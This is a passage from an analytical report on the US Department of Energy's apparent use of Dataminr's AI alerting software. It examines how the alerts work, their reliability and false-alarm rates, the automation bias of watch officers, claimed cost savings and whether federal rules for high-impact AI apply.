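| 14:03 | Someone else in the county posts: "That concert was fire" |
| 14:04 | The county fire service posts: "Crews at brush fire, Mill Road" |
| 14:05 | The five-minute window closes, and the software groups the messages |
| 14:06 | The software places the fire, checks the distance, writes a caption and sends the alert |

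Suppose that "Mill Road" has a rarity score of 5, "brush" 4, "smoke", "crews" and "concert" 3 each, and "fire" 2. The software ignores the other words. The driver and the fire service both used "brush", "fire" and "Mill Road". Their messages' similarity is the sum of the squared scores of the shared words (16 + 4 + 25 = 45) divided by the product of the two messages' lengths. A message's length is the square root of the sum of its own squared scores, which is √54 for both messages. Their similarity is therefore 45 ÷ 54, or 0.83.

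The photo's caption scores 0.79 against the driver's post and 0.58 against the fire service's. The concert post shares only the common word "fire" with the driver's post and scores 0.15 against it. If the software requires a score of at least 0.5, the three posts about the fire form one group and the concert post is excluded. Each of the four posts came in a different minute, so the one-minute groups would have separated them.

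The software now looks up Mill Road and gets a point 4.0 km north and 4.5 km east of the site. The distance is √(4.0² + 4.5²), or about 6.0 km. That is less than 10 km and the topic is fire, so the site's staff receive a message five minutes after the first post: "Brush fire reported near Mill Road: Fire Department via Social Media."

The same fire would have failed the distance test if the posts had named only the nearest town and the centre of that town were 11 km from the site. The alert also marks a single point, so a spreading fire could be well inside the circle before a new post moves that point.

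The test for unusual volume would also have failed. Three posts in five minutes, where the software expected none, give a deviation of 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6, far below 10, the upper limit for ordinary conversation. To be useful around a remote site, a system has to act on a few posts, or even one. Dataminr's current software can probably do that, since its caption models accept a single post as input, but one mistaken post may then be enough to cause a false alarm.

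### What the company has added since

A single alert goes out of date quickly. In 2024 Dataminr launched ReGenAI, which rewrites a short summary whenever new information comes in. The Hawaii slides show how its summary of the Baltimore bridge collapse changed. The 2:11 a.m. version described a container vessel hitting the bridge and several spans collapsing. The 2:28 version added that construction workers had been on the bridge, and by 3:00 the summary named the ship and reported at least seven workers unaccounted for. An officer who starts a shift during an event can read one paragraph instead of five alerts. But since the text keeps changing, anyone who acts on it should save the version they saw.

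Intel Agents followed in 2025. These AI agents are programs that use language models to choose what to search for next. According to HSToday's *Dataminr Unveils Agentic AI Roadmap*, which relays the company's announcement, they generate and answer hundreds of questions about each event, using incoming data, Dataminr's archive of past events and the wider internet. For a wildfire, the company says, they can describe the projected spread and the communities most at risk. A site manager would be wise to check such a projection against one from fire specialists, because the announcement doesn't explain how the agents produce it.

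The 2026 product, First Alert Advanced, combines these functions with predictions and a search of public information for corroboration, including official statements and images taken on the ground. Dataminr's product page, *Autonomous Real-Time Intelligence*, says the predictions draw on patterns in more than ten years of archived events.

Corroboration would help catch a single mistaken post if the sources are independent, but ten accounts repeating one rumour are still one source. Jaimes listed real-time corroboration and duplicate detection as research topics in 2023, so the company knew that neither was simple. Forecasts of serious accidents at nuclear weapons plants deserve much less trust than forecasts of brush fires or highway closures, because an archive of past events should contain plenty of fires and closures but will contain very few such accidents.

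It is unknown whether DOE uses any of these additions. ReGenAI was already on the market when the department's tool went into service. Intel Agents for physical events were in a limited trial during 2025, with general release expected that November. FedScoop reports only one technique from the inventory, natural language processing, which would cover reading posts, finding place names and writing captions. That doesn't show whether DOE also receives alerts from pictures, dispatch radio or aircraft signals.

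## How fast and how reliable are the alerts?

Dataminr's alerts have reached some customers before the news did, but there appears to be no public, independent measurement of how often the alerts are late, wrong or missing. The evidence on speed is mostly a handful of cases that the company or its customers chose.

| Event | Claimed lead | Ahead of | Who supplied the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing of Osama bin Laden, May 2011 | 4 minutes | The tweet that broke the news | Dataminr's founder, who gave the time of the alert |
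| Mass shooting in Buffalo, May 2022 | 1 hour | CNN | Dataminr staff |
| Oklahoma tornadoes, April 2024 | No figure | Not stated | A state emergency official and Dataminr |
| Air collision over the Potomac, January 2025 | At least 20 to 30 minutes | Local news | An unnamed military watch centre |

### Early compared with what?

Dataminr became well known for its alert about Osama bin Laden's death, and accounts of its lead range from four minutes to four hours. Ted Bailey, the founder, said the company sent the alert at 10:20 p.m. Eastern time, based on 19 messages. That was four minutes before Keith Urbahn, a former Pentagon official, tweeted the news, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Real-time data mining comes to Twitter*. Poynter (2012) reports that Urbahn had heard it from a television news producer, so some journalists already had the tip, even though the alert came before the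 news was published.

The longer lead times come from comparing the alert with a later event. International Business Times' *Dataminr, Bin Laden Death Detector, Sets Twitter Deal* reports 19 minutes from the alert until share futures rose, then another 85 until President Obama's announcement. But Obama began speaking at about 11:35 p.m., 75 minutes after the alert. The four-hour lead reported in Route Fifty's *Right on bin Laden, analyst would use tweets to predict future* (2012) doesn't match Bailey's own timing.

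The Potomac case is more recent and closer to a DOE watch officer's work. A military watch centre, which Dataminr quotes without naming, said the company provided "the very first indications" of the crash. The NTSB (2026), the federal accident investigation agency, puts the collision at about 8:48 p.m. CNN wrote in a newsletter the next day that newsrooms heard of a "small plane" crash shortly after 9 p.m. A lead of 20 to 30 minutes is possible if the alert went out almost at once and "local news" means on-air coverage. Dataminr's page doesn't give the time of the alert, so the lead can't be checked.

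The airport's control tower raised the alarm at 8:48 and the first unit arrived within 10 minutes, according to remarks by Washington's fire chief reported by Good Morning America, so emergency crews didn't need the alert. It saved the watch centre time because the centre wasn't in that chain of calls.

A deputy police chief in Syracuse, New York, made much the same point when Dataminr staff presented First Alert to a city group that reviews new technology. The staff cited their one-hour lead over CNN on the Buffalo shooting. The deputy chief responded that the department usually hears from county emergency management, not from the news an hour later, according to the minutes, City of Syracuse's *ST Meeting #27* (2022).

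The fair comparison for an alert to DOE's Emergency Operations Center is the site's own telephone call. Under the 2024 order, that call could come up to an hour after discovery, so an alert might well arrive first. Neither DOE nor Dataminr has published how often this happens.

Oklahoma's emergency managers described a different benefit of First Alert, which put local news, pictures of damage and weather service information on one screen during the April 2024 tornadoes. The state says this helped it send out assessment teams sooner. Dataminr's *How a State Emergency Management Department Cuts Response Time* (2025) also mentions a pipeline explosion in rural Oklahoma as the sort of event that "might not be reported immediately". The explosion is the nearest published case to an accident beside a remote DOE site. Dataminr gives no times for either event.

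Some alerts can't arrive much earlier than official information because they relay it. Dataminr's *First Alert in Action* (2024) includes a sample alert, based on an official post, that US forces had shot down an object over Lake Huron. Another, about a pause in Army National Guard helicopter flights, came from local news. In both cases, the software was useful because it helped customers notice the announcement sooner without having to watch for it.

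### Why successes don't give an error rate

A list of successes isn't enough to calculate an error rate, because it doesn't show how many alerts were wrong or how many events produced no alert. If 1% of Dataminr's roughly 400,000 daily alerts were wrong, the company would send 4,000 wrong alerts a day and still have many successes to publish on its website. Missed events are even harder to count because there is no alert to check.

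Dataminr advertises a "90% reduction in irrelevant alerts", a figure from a study it commissioned. The study compares the product with whatever customers used before, but the number of irrelevant alerts they received then is unknown, so the number they still receive is also unknown. At the Syracuse meeting, a participant asked whether anyone had audited the company's algorithms. The only answer recorded in the minutes is that social media companies have to approve public-sector clients.

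The best independent evidence is about what users think. Thurman and Hensmann (2023), in *Social media monitoring apps in news work*, surveyed UK journalists in 2018 and found 35 who used paid monitoring apps, including 22 who used Dataminr. Of the Dataminr users, 46% relied on it to alert them to newsworthy events, but only 10% used it to verify people or content. Among users of all paid apps, 19% agreed that the apps showed them more credible material than social media did directly, 19% disagreed and the rest did neither. Jono Hutchison of *The Telegraph* said he would never run a story purely on something he had seen on Dataminr. The sample is tiny and eight years old, but it suggests that professionals who liked the speed still did their own checking.

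People who had worked with Dataminr gave a harsher account in The Intercept's *Twitter Surveillance Startup Targets Communities of Color for Police* (2020). Two said staff were under pressure to meet quotas and impress police customers, and one described colleagues "creating content in their heads that isn't there". The company replied that AI alone generated 97% of its alerts, a figure that baffled the sources. Such quotas would tend to produce false alarms, but the accounts are anonymous and describe an older, more manual operation.

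### What an independent audit can reveal

New York City has audited a different alerting product, and the results show what may be hidden behind a good headline figure. ShotSpotter uses microphones to detect gunfire and sends alerts to the police. Its performance, like Dataminr's, has two sides:

- **Recall** is the share of real events that the system detects: events detected ÷ all real events.
- **Precision** is the share of alerts that are right: correct alerts ÷ all alerts sent.

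A system that sends an alert about everything has perfect recall but very low precision. Limiting alerts to events that are certain raises precision but lowers recall.

ShotSpotter's contract set a 90% target for detecting gunfire, and the company met it most of the time outside Manhattan. But police confirmed a shooting after only 8% to 20% of the alerts in the months auditors sampled, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*. Of the 940 alerts in June 2023, officers confirmed 122 as shootings, found 47 to be something else and could not determine what caused the other 771. They spent about 427 hours on the alerts they did not confirm.

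The police department fairly objected that an unconfirmed shot may still have been real. Precision that month was somewhere between 13%, if every unsettled alert was false, and 95%, if every one was real. The department did not collect the follow-up information that would have narrowed this range, and DOE would have the same problem if its watch officers did not record how each alert turned out.

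The contract's formula was also flawed because it counted every alert as a success, even a false one. It divided the number of alerts by the number of alerts plus missed shootings. In January 2022, Manhattan had 102 alerts and 20 missed shootings, for a score of 84%. Another 398 alerts, all false, would have raised the score to 96%.

The audit also found a smaller time saving than claimed. According to published data, officers reached the scene five minutes sooner after ShotSpotter alerts than after emergency calls. When the auditors compared the two sets of records for June 2023, the difference was 1 minute 38 seconds. Dataminr's figures may not be similarly overstated, since microphones and public posts fail in different ways, but DOE has good reason to ask how a vendor calculates any figure it offers.

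### How well research systems summarise a crisis

Academic tests offer another rough guide. The best known is CrisisFACTS, a series of competitions within the Text Retrieval Conference, which the US standards institute NIST runs. Teams receive a stream of posts and news about a disaster, along with questions that emergency responders would want answered, and their software must produce a summary for each day. *DQNC2S* (2024) lists the 2022 events, including the Lilac wildfire in California, with 45,578 pieces of text and 52 questions, and Hurricane Florence, with 180,286 pieces over 15 days.

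Scores were low in the 2023 round, which covered 10 disasters. *Multi-Query Focused Disaster Summarization via Instruction-Based Prompting* (2024) reports that the average system had a recall of 7.83 out of 100. The best system in that paper, built on the Llama language model, averaged 15.99, meaning its summaries captured about one in six of the facts the assessors were looking for. Its recall ranged from 9.56 to 20.32 depending on the disaster.

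The test measured how well competitors chose facts, not whether they noticed an event, because they already knew which disaster they were summarising. The result therefore doesn't mean that Dataminr misses five events out of six. A summary also has limited room, and language models have improved a great deal since 2023. Even so, an operations centre shouldn't assume a road is open because a summary doesn't mention a closure.

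A common way of testing such systems can overstate how well they work as a crisis unfolds. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) tested software that classifies the feelings expressed in social media comments, using comments from Bangladesh's 2024 uprising. Models trained on earlier phases of the crisis scored about 19 to 28 points lower on later phases. The points are on a 0-to-100 scale of macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each category and averages the results. Researchers often shuffle all their posts together before dividing them into training and test sets, which hides this drop because the model has already seen examples from every phase.

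Sorting comments by sentiment is a different task from spotting a fire, so the size of the drop may not carry over. But a vendor that tests its software on old events in its own archive could still get a flattering result, so DOE would learn more from a trial on events that happen after the software is installed.

### Why most alerts could be false alarms

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if the events it looks for are rare. In a hypothetical example, the software considers 10,000 possible events near DOE sites, of which 20 matter to the department. It detects 95% of those 20 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,980, producing 19 correct alerts and about 200 false ones.

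| | Matters | Does not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 19 | about 200 | about 219 |
| No alert | 1 | about 9,780 | about 9,781 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Recall is 95%, but precision is 19 ÷ 219, or about 9%, so roughly ten out of every eleven alerts are false alarms. The software wrongly flags only 2% of unimportant events, but these outnumber important events 499 to 1, so most alerts are still false.

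Whether this is tolerable depends on the period the 10,000 events cover. If they cover a month, the watch officer gets about seven alerts a day and can look into each one. If they cover a day, an alert arrives every six or seven minutes.

Suppose the officer checks every alert with a second source, such as the county fire dispatcher, and that source confirms 90% of the events that matter and wrongly confirms 5% of those that don't. About 17 true alerts and 10 false ones would remain, and precision would rise from 9% to 63%. But two more real events would go unconfirmed, so an officer who threw out every unconfirmed alert would miss three of the 20 events instead of one. It is safer to keep unconfirmed alerts open and check them again.

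If the "second source" is only a group of accounts repeating the first post, it might also confirm 60% of the false alerts. Precision would then be about 12%, hardly better than before, even though the officer would feel much more confident in the alerts.

DOE could also narrow its settings. Suppose doing so cuts the share of unimportant events flagged from 2% to 0.5%, but lowers recall to 80%. The officer would then have fewer alerts to check, 16 true and 50 false, but would miss four events. For a department with nuclear weapons plants, that would be a poor trade-off if a false alarm takes one telephone call to check, and a better one if each alert sets off a chain of calls.

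The department could replace the invented figures with figures from its own records. Watch officers would have to note what each alert turned out to be, then compare the alerts with every emergency that sites reported. Recall would take years to estimate precisely because serious events are rare. Even if the tool caught all of the first ten, its true recall could plausibly be as low as 74%.

### Where the errors come from

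On May 22, 2023, a picture of black smoke beside what looked like a government building spread on Twitter with claims of an explosion near the Pentagon. The picture was almost certainly made with AI, and one of the accounts that shared it posed as a Bloomberg news feed. Share prices dipped briefly. The fire department in Arlington, Virginia, then announced that there had been no explosion.

In an older hoax, on September 11, 2014, text messages and social media posts described an explosion at a chemical plant in Centerville, Louisiana, and some blamed the militant group ISIS. Local officials and the company said nothing had happened. The hoaxers used many accounts and a fake screenshot of CNN's home page to support the story, so a system that counted matching posts could have treated the posts as corroboration.

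Software that recognises AI-generated material may help, and *CrisisFake* (2026) examines how well benchmarks test it on disaster posts. But people can also write false posts by hand. For a DOE watch officer, the best check is to telephone the site on a number already on file. According to Poynter's *Globe and Mail falls for hoax tweet, falsely reports ex-NSA chief's death*, the Canadian newspaper had guidelines that said "if in doubt, wait". An operations centre often can't wait, but it can label a message "unconfirmed" while somebody makes the call.

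Genuine official messages can cause false alarms too. Fortune's *New York City Is Warned of an Impending Tsunami* (2018) reported that people in New York received a tsunami warning on their phones in February 2018. The weather company AccuWeather had passed on a National Weather Service test as though it were real. DOE sites regularly hold emergency exercises, and a neighbour's photo of one could look like a real emergency. Giving watch officers the exercise calendar would deal with most of these cases.

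Old pictures are a related problem. One of The Intercept's sources said that Dataminr staff flagged photos for police but "had no idea how old they were", because people save and repost them. A picture of last year's wildfire could easily resurface when smoke appears this year. Stephen Jones of the Press Association told Thurman and Hensmann that the news agency uses reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of a picture online. This can't identify an old picture that is being published for the first time, so the officer should also compare the weather, vegetation and daylight in the picture with current conditions.

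Alerts can give the wrong location for a real event. Another source told The Intercept that Dataminr sometimes used software to guess people's locations from their past tweets, with "not necessarily any degree of accuracy". When a member of the Syracuse group asked how First Alert gets its locations, a company representative said she would have to find out. Neither account shows how the current product performs. Before deciding which site to call, an officer can check the location by opening the original post and asking the county dispatcher for a road or landmark.

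A generated summary can add errors. In December 2024, Apple's software condensed BBC news notifications into a false statement that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murder, had shot himself. Apple suspended its summaries for news apps the following month. A summary can also accurately repeat a source that is wrong. CNN noted that on the night of the Potomac collision, a local television reporter relayed word of four survivors, but nobody had survived.

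If each statement linked to its source, an officer could catch the first kind of error quickly. *Where did you get that?* (2025) studies ways to add these links, using CrisisFACTS, which models the work of a federal emergency analyst writing a report on a fire or flood. Catching the second kind requires checking the posts themselves. When *MTLTS* (2021) added a component that judged whether tweets were true, the share of verified tweets in its summaries improved by 11.9% overall.

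The hardest failure to notice is a lack of posts from a badly hit area. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the researcher Kate Crawford pointed out that most tweets about the storm came from Manhattan, although other places suffered worse damage. Manhattan had more people with smartphones, while power cuts and flat batteries kept people offline in the worst-hit areas. The number of posts was therefore a misleading guide to where the damage was worst.

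Many DOE sites would produce few phone reports even with the power on. Idaho National Laboratory covers about 890 square miles of desert, and workers at weapons sites can't take personal phones into many secure areas. Satellites, fire cameras, weather stations and dispatch radio are the natural alternatives because they don't depend on a passer-by with a phone. Watch officers also need to remember that a lack of alerts from these sites doesn't mean nothing is happening.

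### The person reading the alerts

The countermeasures above mostly rely on a watch officer who keeps checking. Psychologists have found that people check less when a machine seems to be doing it for them, a tendency they call automation bias. People then overlook problems the machine did not flag (omission errors) or follow the machine when other information shows that it is wrong (commission errors).

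In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, volunteers performed a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and others with ordinary instruments alone. When the aid failed to announce an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, users followed it about 65% of the time, even though their instruments were correct.

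These were students in a laboratory, and a watch officer has more training and more at stake. But Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who reviewed the research in 2010, found automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Users of news-monitoring apps may also show it. For *Social Media, Surveillance, and News Work* (2017), Thurman had 81 trainee journalists try several of these apps, though not Dataminr's. Thurman and Hensmann later noted that the trainees tended to assume that what the apps showed them was mostly verified, whereas the experienced journalists in their own study did not.

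Frequent false alarms, by contrast, lead people to ignore alerts. James Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that about 90% of participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. If only 9% of alerts matter, as in the invented example, an officer who behaved this way would act on about one in eleven. Alerts contain more information than a buzzer, so the officer could pick out the serious ones better than chance, but would probably still miss some of the 19 real events.

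In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An operations centre could apply this by having officers record which second source they checked before passing on an alert, and by reviewing a sample of those records. Rewarding officers only for speed might well increase errors.

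Training helps if trainees see the tool fail. In a 2008 study by Elin Bahner and colleagues, some trainees experienced an automated aid's mistakes while learning to run a simulated process-control system. They checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, although the training did not fully solve the problem. DOE's exercises could include a hoax, an old photo and a fire reported in the wrong place.

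In another experiment by Skitka's group, two-person crews made as many of these errors as people working alone, so adding a second officer may not help much. Warning participants about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, presumably because learning to doubt the machine's messages doesn't help when there is no message. Officers could learn of events the software missed by regularly calling sites and county dispatchers, whether or not an alert has arrived.

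## Whose work does the tool replace, and what does it save?

A watch officer still has to check Dataminr's alerts, so the tool can't replace everyone who monitors for incidents. The "large team" in DOE's inventory entry could be software staff who would have built an alerting system or watch staff who would have searched public sources for incidents. Any claim of savings depends on which group DOE meant, because the two would cost different amounts.

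### The "large team"

DOE's wording suggests that the team would consist of software staff. The department says the team "would be required for coding and development", which most people would take to mean programming, and the quoted sentence does not mention searching or monitoring. "Would be required" also suggests that the team never existed, so the sentence could be true even if no one at DOE lost a job.

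The work saved could also be the watch staff's. "Coding" can mean labelling reports by type of event, as analysts do when they build a database of incidents. And at least one Dataminr customer has justified the product by citing the analysts it would otherwise have had to hire. Forrester's *The Total Economic Impact™ Of Dataminr First Alert* (2025), which Dataminr commissioned, quotes a senior detective who recalled telling superiors that the same coverage would take "at least two additional personnel" reading public information all day. A DOE official might have made a similar argument, which someone else then garbled for the inventory. But this reading doesn't easily explain the word "development", so the work is more likely the software team's.

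DOE could plausibly have built the system in-house, since it develops some of its own AI tools. It introduced a chatbot called EnerGPT in 2024 and later expanded it into a suite called Joulix. Joulix would not be a substitute for Dataminr, however. It gained the ability to retrieve information from the internet in 2025, but with a delay of roughly 20 hours, according to MeriTalk (2026). That is too long for an emergency such as a brush fire. A real-time system would have needed its own developers and access to data from social media companies.

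Stephen Weymouth, the Georgetown professor quoted by FedScoop, spoke of "building and staffing" such a system. The phrase covers both the programmers who would have built it and the people who would have run it afterward.

Weymouth's warning against relying on an unproven system matters for savings as well as safety. If the software misses incidents that a team would have caught, DOE can't estimate its savings just by comparing the price of the software with the cost of the team. Weymouth added that relying on vendors can create unforeseen security and privacy weaknesses.

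### The staff who left in 2025

Readers may connect the tool with DOE's 2025 staff cuts. *DOE's 2025 in Review* (Kizer, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3,050 employees, or 19.6% of federal staff, left under the Deferred Resignation Program, which let federal workers resign in return for several months of paid leave. It also gives 3,050 as the net fall in headcount from the previous September, so the number may include people who left in other ways. The next-largest annual fall in its figures, which go back to 2015, was 367.

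Separately, in February 2025 NNSA dismissed employees still on probation, then reversed most of the dismissals within days. Press reports put the number dismissed at up to 350, while DOE said it was fewer than 50.

There is no public evidence that DOE bought the tool to cover for these people or dismissed anyone because of it. DOE is unlikely to have bought it to cover for them, because it had probably chosen Dataminr in 2024. The government first offered deferred resignation on January 28, 2025, and the NNSA dismissals followed about two weeks later.

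The cuts could still have changed how DOE uses the tool, because a watch team with fewer people may rely more on Dataminr's alerts. But the figures from Kizer and colleagues cover the whole department, and it is unknown whether the Emergency Operations Center lost anyone.

### What DOE may have paid

Ordinary web searches turn up no DOE or NNSA contract for Dataminr. This is weak evidence that no record exists, because USAspending, the federal spending database, could list the purchase under another company's name. New York City's fire department, for instance, renewed its First Alert licences through Savant Financial Technologies in April 2026, according to FDNY's *Dataminr First Alert Licenses* (2026).

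DOE also buys this kind of software through intermediaries. In the same month the Dataminr tool went into service, the department's *Intent to Sole Source* (2025) announced that its Office of Fossil Energy planned to buy social media monitoring from "Winvale Group/Meltwater". Meltwater makes the software and Winvale resells it. The private contractors that run most DOE sites also buy software themselves, and their purchases might not appear as separate federal contracts.

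The Drug Enforcement Administration's *Notice of Intent* (2023) said the agency would negotiate with Dataminr for First Alert licences without competitive bidding. If DOE did the same, there may be a similar notice.

Prices elsewhere give a rough idea of what DOE might pay:

| Customer | Price of First Alert |
|---|---|
| New York City's fire department | $75,399 for a renewal in 2026 |
| Forrester's model organisation | $100,000 in the first year, for 15 users |
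| Defense Information Systems Agency | Up to $2,586,075 over four years from September 2023 |

The defence agency had committed $600,000 of its total by May 2025, according to the contract-tracking site HigherGov. If DOE bought First Alert for a single watch centre, a price near $100,000 a year is plausible. Licences for many sites could cost several times that.

### The Forrester study

The most detailed claim about what Dataminr saves its customers is in the Forrester study of July 2025. Forrester interviewed six people from education, law enforcement, legal services and defence who had used First Alert. It combined their answers into a "composite organization", an imaginary regional public body with a 15-person operations centre, and estimated that body's costs and benefits over three years.

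The benefits came to $1,439,250 and the costs to $279,951, both in present value, which counts future money for less than money today. The return on investment is the difference divided by the costs:

($1,439,250 − $279,951) ÷ $279,951 = 414%

About 70% of the benefits come from the 54,692 hours that analysts supposedly no longer spend on irrelevant information. Forrester assumes that they would otherwise examine 150,000 items in the first year, at seven minutes each, and that First Alert removes 90% of the irrelevant ones. But it applies the 90% to all items, relevant or not. This saves 15,750 hours in the first year, and the number grows by 15% a year with the volume of information. Forrester values each hour at $50, counts only half of that because people don't spend all their freed time productively, and takes off another 10% for uncertainty.

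Those last two adjustments are sensible, but the hours themselves are not credible. Forrester also credits the tool with saving time on finding events and writing reports. Added together, the savings exceed all the hours the analysts work, using the 160-hour month that Forrester uses elsewhere in the study:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Total hours they work | 19,200 | 21,120 | 23,040 |
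| Hours the tool saves them | 20,350 | 23,317 | 26,685 |

The most likely explanation is that the model counts reading that nobody did. One interviewee said there had been "more information than we could look at in a full day". Software that reads what staff never got to can benefit an organisation a great deal, but it doesn't save their wages. Without the 54,692 hours, the return falls from 414% to 53%.

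The number of analysts also rises from 10 to 12 after the imaginary organisation buys the tool, so its payroll goes up. In the one clear case of replacement from the interviews, an educational institution no longer has a full-time person scanning public posts during major events. A police operations director described a more common outcome, in which a team took on 20% to 30% more work without hiring.

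The claimed 50% faster response, from four hours to two per critical event, adds only about $21,000 to the benefits in the model, and much of that comes from responding to fewer events. The organisation acts on 15 events in the first year without First Alert and eight with it. Forrester says the tool helps analysts find risks they used to miss, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of almost half in the events acted on. The seven missing events might have been false alarms, but if they were real, a nuclear weapons site would be unlikely to count ignoring them as a saving.

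This evidence doesn't measure what DOE saves. None of the six interviewees worked in energy or described guarding a nuclear site, and DOE may not even use First Alert. Four hours is also a poor baseline for DOE, whose 2024 rules gave sites at most an hour to notify headquarters. Finally, DOE probably meant savings on the cost of building a system, but Forrester measured analysts' time.

### The $74 million for two other tools

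On July 16, 2026, Bridget Carper Arnone, a deputy chief information officer at DOE, estimated that the department's AI tool Joulix and a data platform called Quanta would save $74 million a year. Neither Nextgov/FCW's *Energy expects $74M in annual savings from new AI and data tools* (2026) nor MeriTalk's report explains how she reached the estimate. It is unclear whether the figure is net of what the tools cost.

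Joulix has 21,000 users, so if it produced all the estimated savings, each user would account for about $3,500 a year. At Forrester's rate of $50 an hour, that is 70 hours a year, or less than an hour and a half a week. People who use a chatbot to draft e-mails and summarise contract proposals could plausibly save that much time, though the department would still have to show that they do.

Carper Arnone's examples mostly involve handling documents faster. DOE's Office of Electricity had three weeks to go through a billion documents, and Quanta cut 200 gigabytes of material to four gigabytes in 12 minutes. The department can compare the time a job like that takes with the time its staff would have needed. Such a comparison is harder for an early warning because nothing serious happens in most weeks.

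The $74 million savings figure does not include Dataminr. Carper Arnone said it covered "just two" tools and that the use-case inventory had "a lot more", without naming the others or estimating their savings. The Office of Management and Budget's inventory form has no field for money, hours or jobs saved, so DOE could suggest that Dataminr saves money without calculating how much.

### What a sound estimate would need

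To estimate the savings, DOE would first have to decide what it would have done without Dataminr. Suppose it would have paid to keep one extra person on duty at all hours to scan public sources. Filling that post would take about five people, allowing for leave. At $50 an hour for the 8,760 hours in a year, it would cost $438,000. If the licence costs $100,000, the tool seems to save $338,000.

But officers also spend time checking alerts. In the invented example used earlier to explain false alarms, the software sent about 219 alerts, of which 19 mattered. If each takes ten minutes to check, the whole batch takes 36.5 hours. The result depends heavily on how often a batch that size arrives:

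| | 219 alerts a month | 219 alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the extra post | $438,000 | $438,000 |
| Licence | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Checking alerts | about $22,000 | about $666,000 |
| Yearly result | saves about $316,000 | loses about $328,000 |

In practice, officers who received 219 alerts a day would start skipping them, so some of the loss would be missed incidents rather than paid hours. The comparison in the table also depends on the person and the software finding the same events, which DOE would have to test before treating one as a replacement for the other.

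If the department would never have funded the extra post, the tool adds an expense without saving any wages. It could still be worth buying, but the department would have to justify it by the warnings it provides.

To calculate the savings over a software team, the department would need to estimate the cost of building the system, buying the data and keeping everything running. Even a good estimate could exaggerate the savings, because the department could have bought a competing product instead. The Pentagon's competition for alerting services drew eight offers, so a rival's price is probably a fairer comparison than the salaries of a large team.

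DOE would also need records of how watch officers spent their time before January 2025. If it didn't keep any, it could still learn something by measuring how many hours staff spend searching before and after the tool reaches sites that don't yet have it. It should count any time saved as money saved only where it leads to fewer positions, less overtime or the cancellation of a planned hire.

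## Do the federal safeguards for high-impact AI apply?

The federal safeguards for high-impact AI probably don't apply to the Dataminr tool, because DOE probably did not label it high-impact. If it had, DOE would have had to put the tool's costs and expected savings in writing, test the software and have an uninvolved colleague review the results. Whether DOE should have used the label is less clear and depends on what watch officers do with the alerts.

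The duties come from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which is the full title of OMB's M-25-21. DOE put the tool into service about three months before OMB issued that memorandum, under the Biden-era memorandum of March 2024 that it replaced. The older rules had two labels for riskier AI, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", which M-25-21 merged into one. Many of the safeguards stayed the same, according to Quinn Anex-Ries of the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

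### Which AI counts as high-impact

AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for something an agency decides or does, and the result has a significant, material, legal or binding effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
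- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including high-value property and sensitive or classified information

Decisions about a fire or an attack near a nuclear weapons plant clearly have effects of this kind. It is harder to tell whether an alert is "a principal basis" for those decisions, because OMB does not define the phrase. The word "a" suggests that a decision can have more than one principal basis, so an alert could still meet the definition if an officer also made a telephone call.

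M-25-21 also lists 15 categories of use that OMB presumes to be high-impact. One covers "safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure or government facilities, emergency services", and several other systems such as traffic control. "Safety-critical functions" naturally reads as applying to every item in that category. On that reading, the category would exclude AI that schedules an emergency office's shifts but could easily include AI that warns a plutonium facility of a nearby chemical leak.

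Another category, the security of government facilities, would apply if guards at a site used the alerts. A third includes social media monitoring, but only in law enforcement.

The list's opening sentence limits it to AI "that serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action". Under a literal reading, the list doesn't cover a tool that only informs people, so the agency has no presumption to rebut. But another passage describes the categories as "automatically presumed to be high-impact", and agencies have often followed that reading, accepting that a tool belongs to a category and then arguing that it isn't a principal basis for any decision or action.

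An agency rebutting the presumption must give its Chief AI Officer a written explanation. The officer must show the explanation to OMB on request and can reverse the decision at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of each such decision, as far as the law allows. If DOE accepted that the Dataminr tool belongs to one of the categories but rejected the high-impact label, a written explanation should exist.

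The Department of Homeland Security has used this route heavily. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counts 46 active uses that were presumed high-impact but that the department determined were not, compared with 51 that it labeled high-impact. For most of the 46, the department said the software only supported decisions. One of the 46 is a Palantir tool that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department argued that the tool's output was only address data in a standard format.

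### Informing an officer or deciding for one?

DOE could make a similar argument, and in ordinary use it would be a good one. A Dataminr alert prompts a watch officer to call a site. People at the site then check their own alarms and thresholds to decide whether they have an emergency. Without the alert, they would probably reach the same decision from the same evidence, though perhaps later.

Under M-25-21, however, AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The memorandum's general discussion of risk also covers AI that "merely informs" a decision and AI that "silently declines to take an action". The second phrase fairly describes a missed alert, although that discussion does not determine which tools count as high-impact.

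The table applies the test to four possible decisions. The situations are illustrations, since DOE has not published its procedure for using the alerts.

| Decision | What it would rest on | Would this make the tool high-impact? |
|---|---|---|
| A watch officer telephones a site | The alert | Probably not, because the call has little effect by itself |
| A site declares an Operational Emergency | The site's own alarms, thresholds and staff | No |
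| A manager sends workers indoors before anyone has confirmed a chemical leak nearby | The alert | Yes |
| Nobody calls a site during a real incident | The absence of an alert, if staff no longer search other sources | Arguably |

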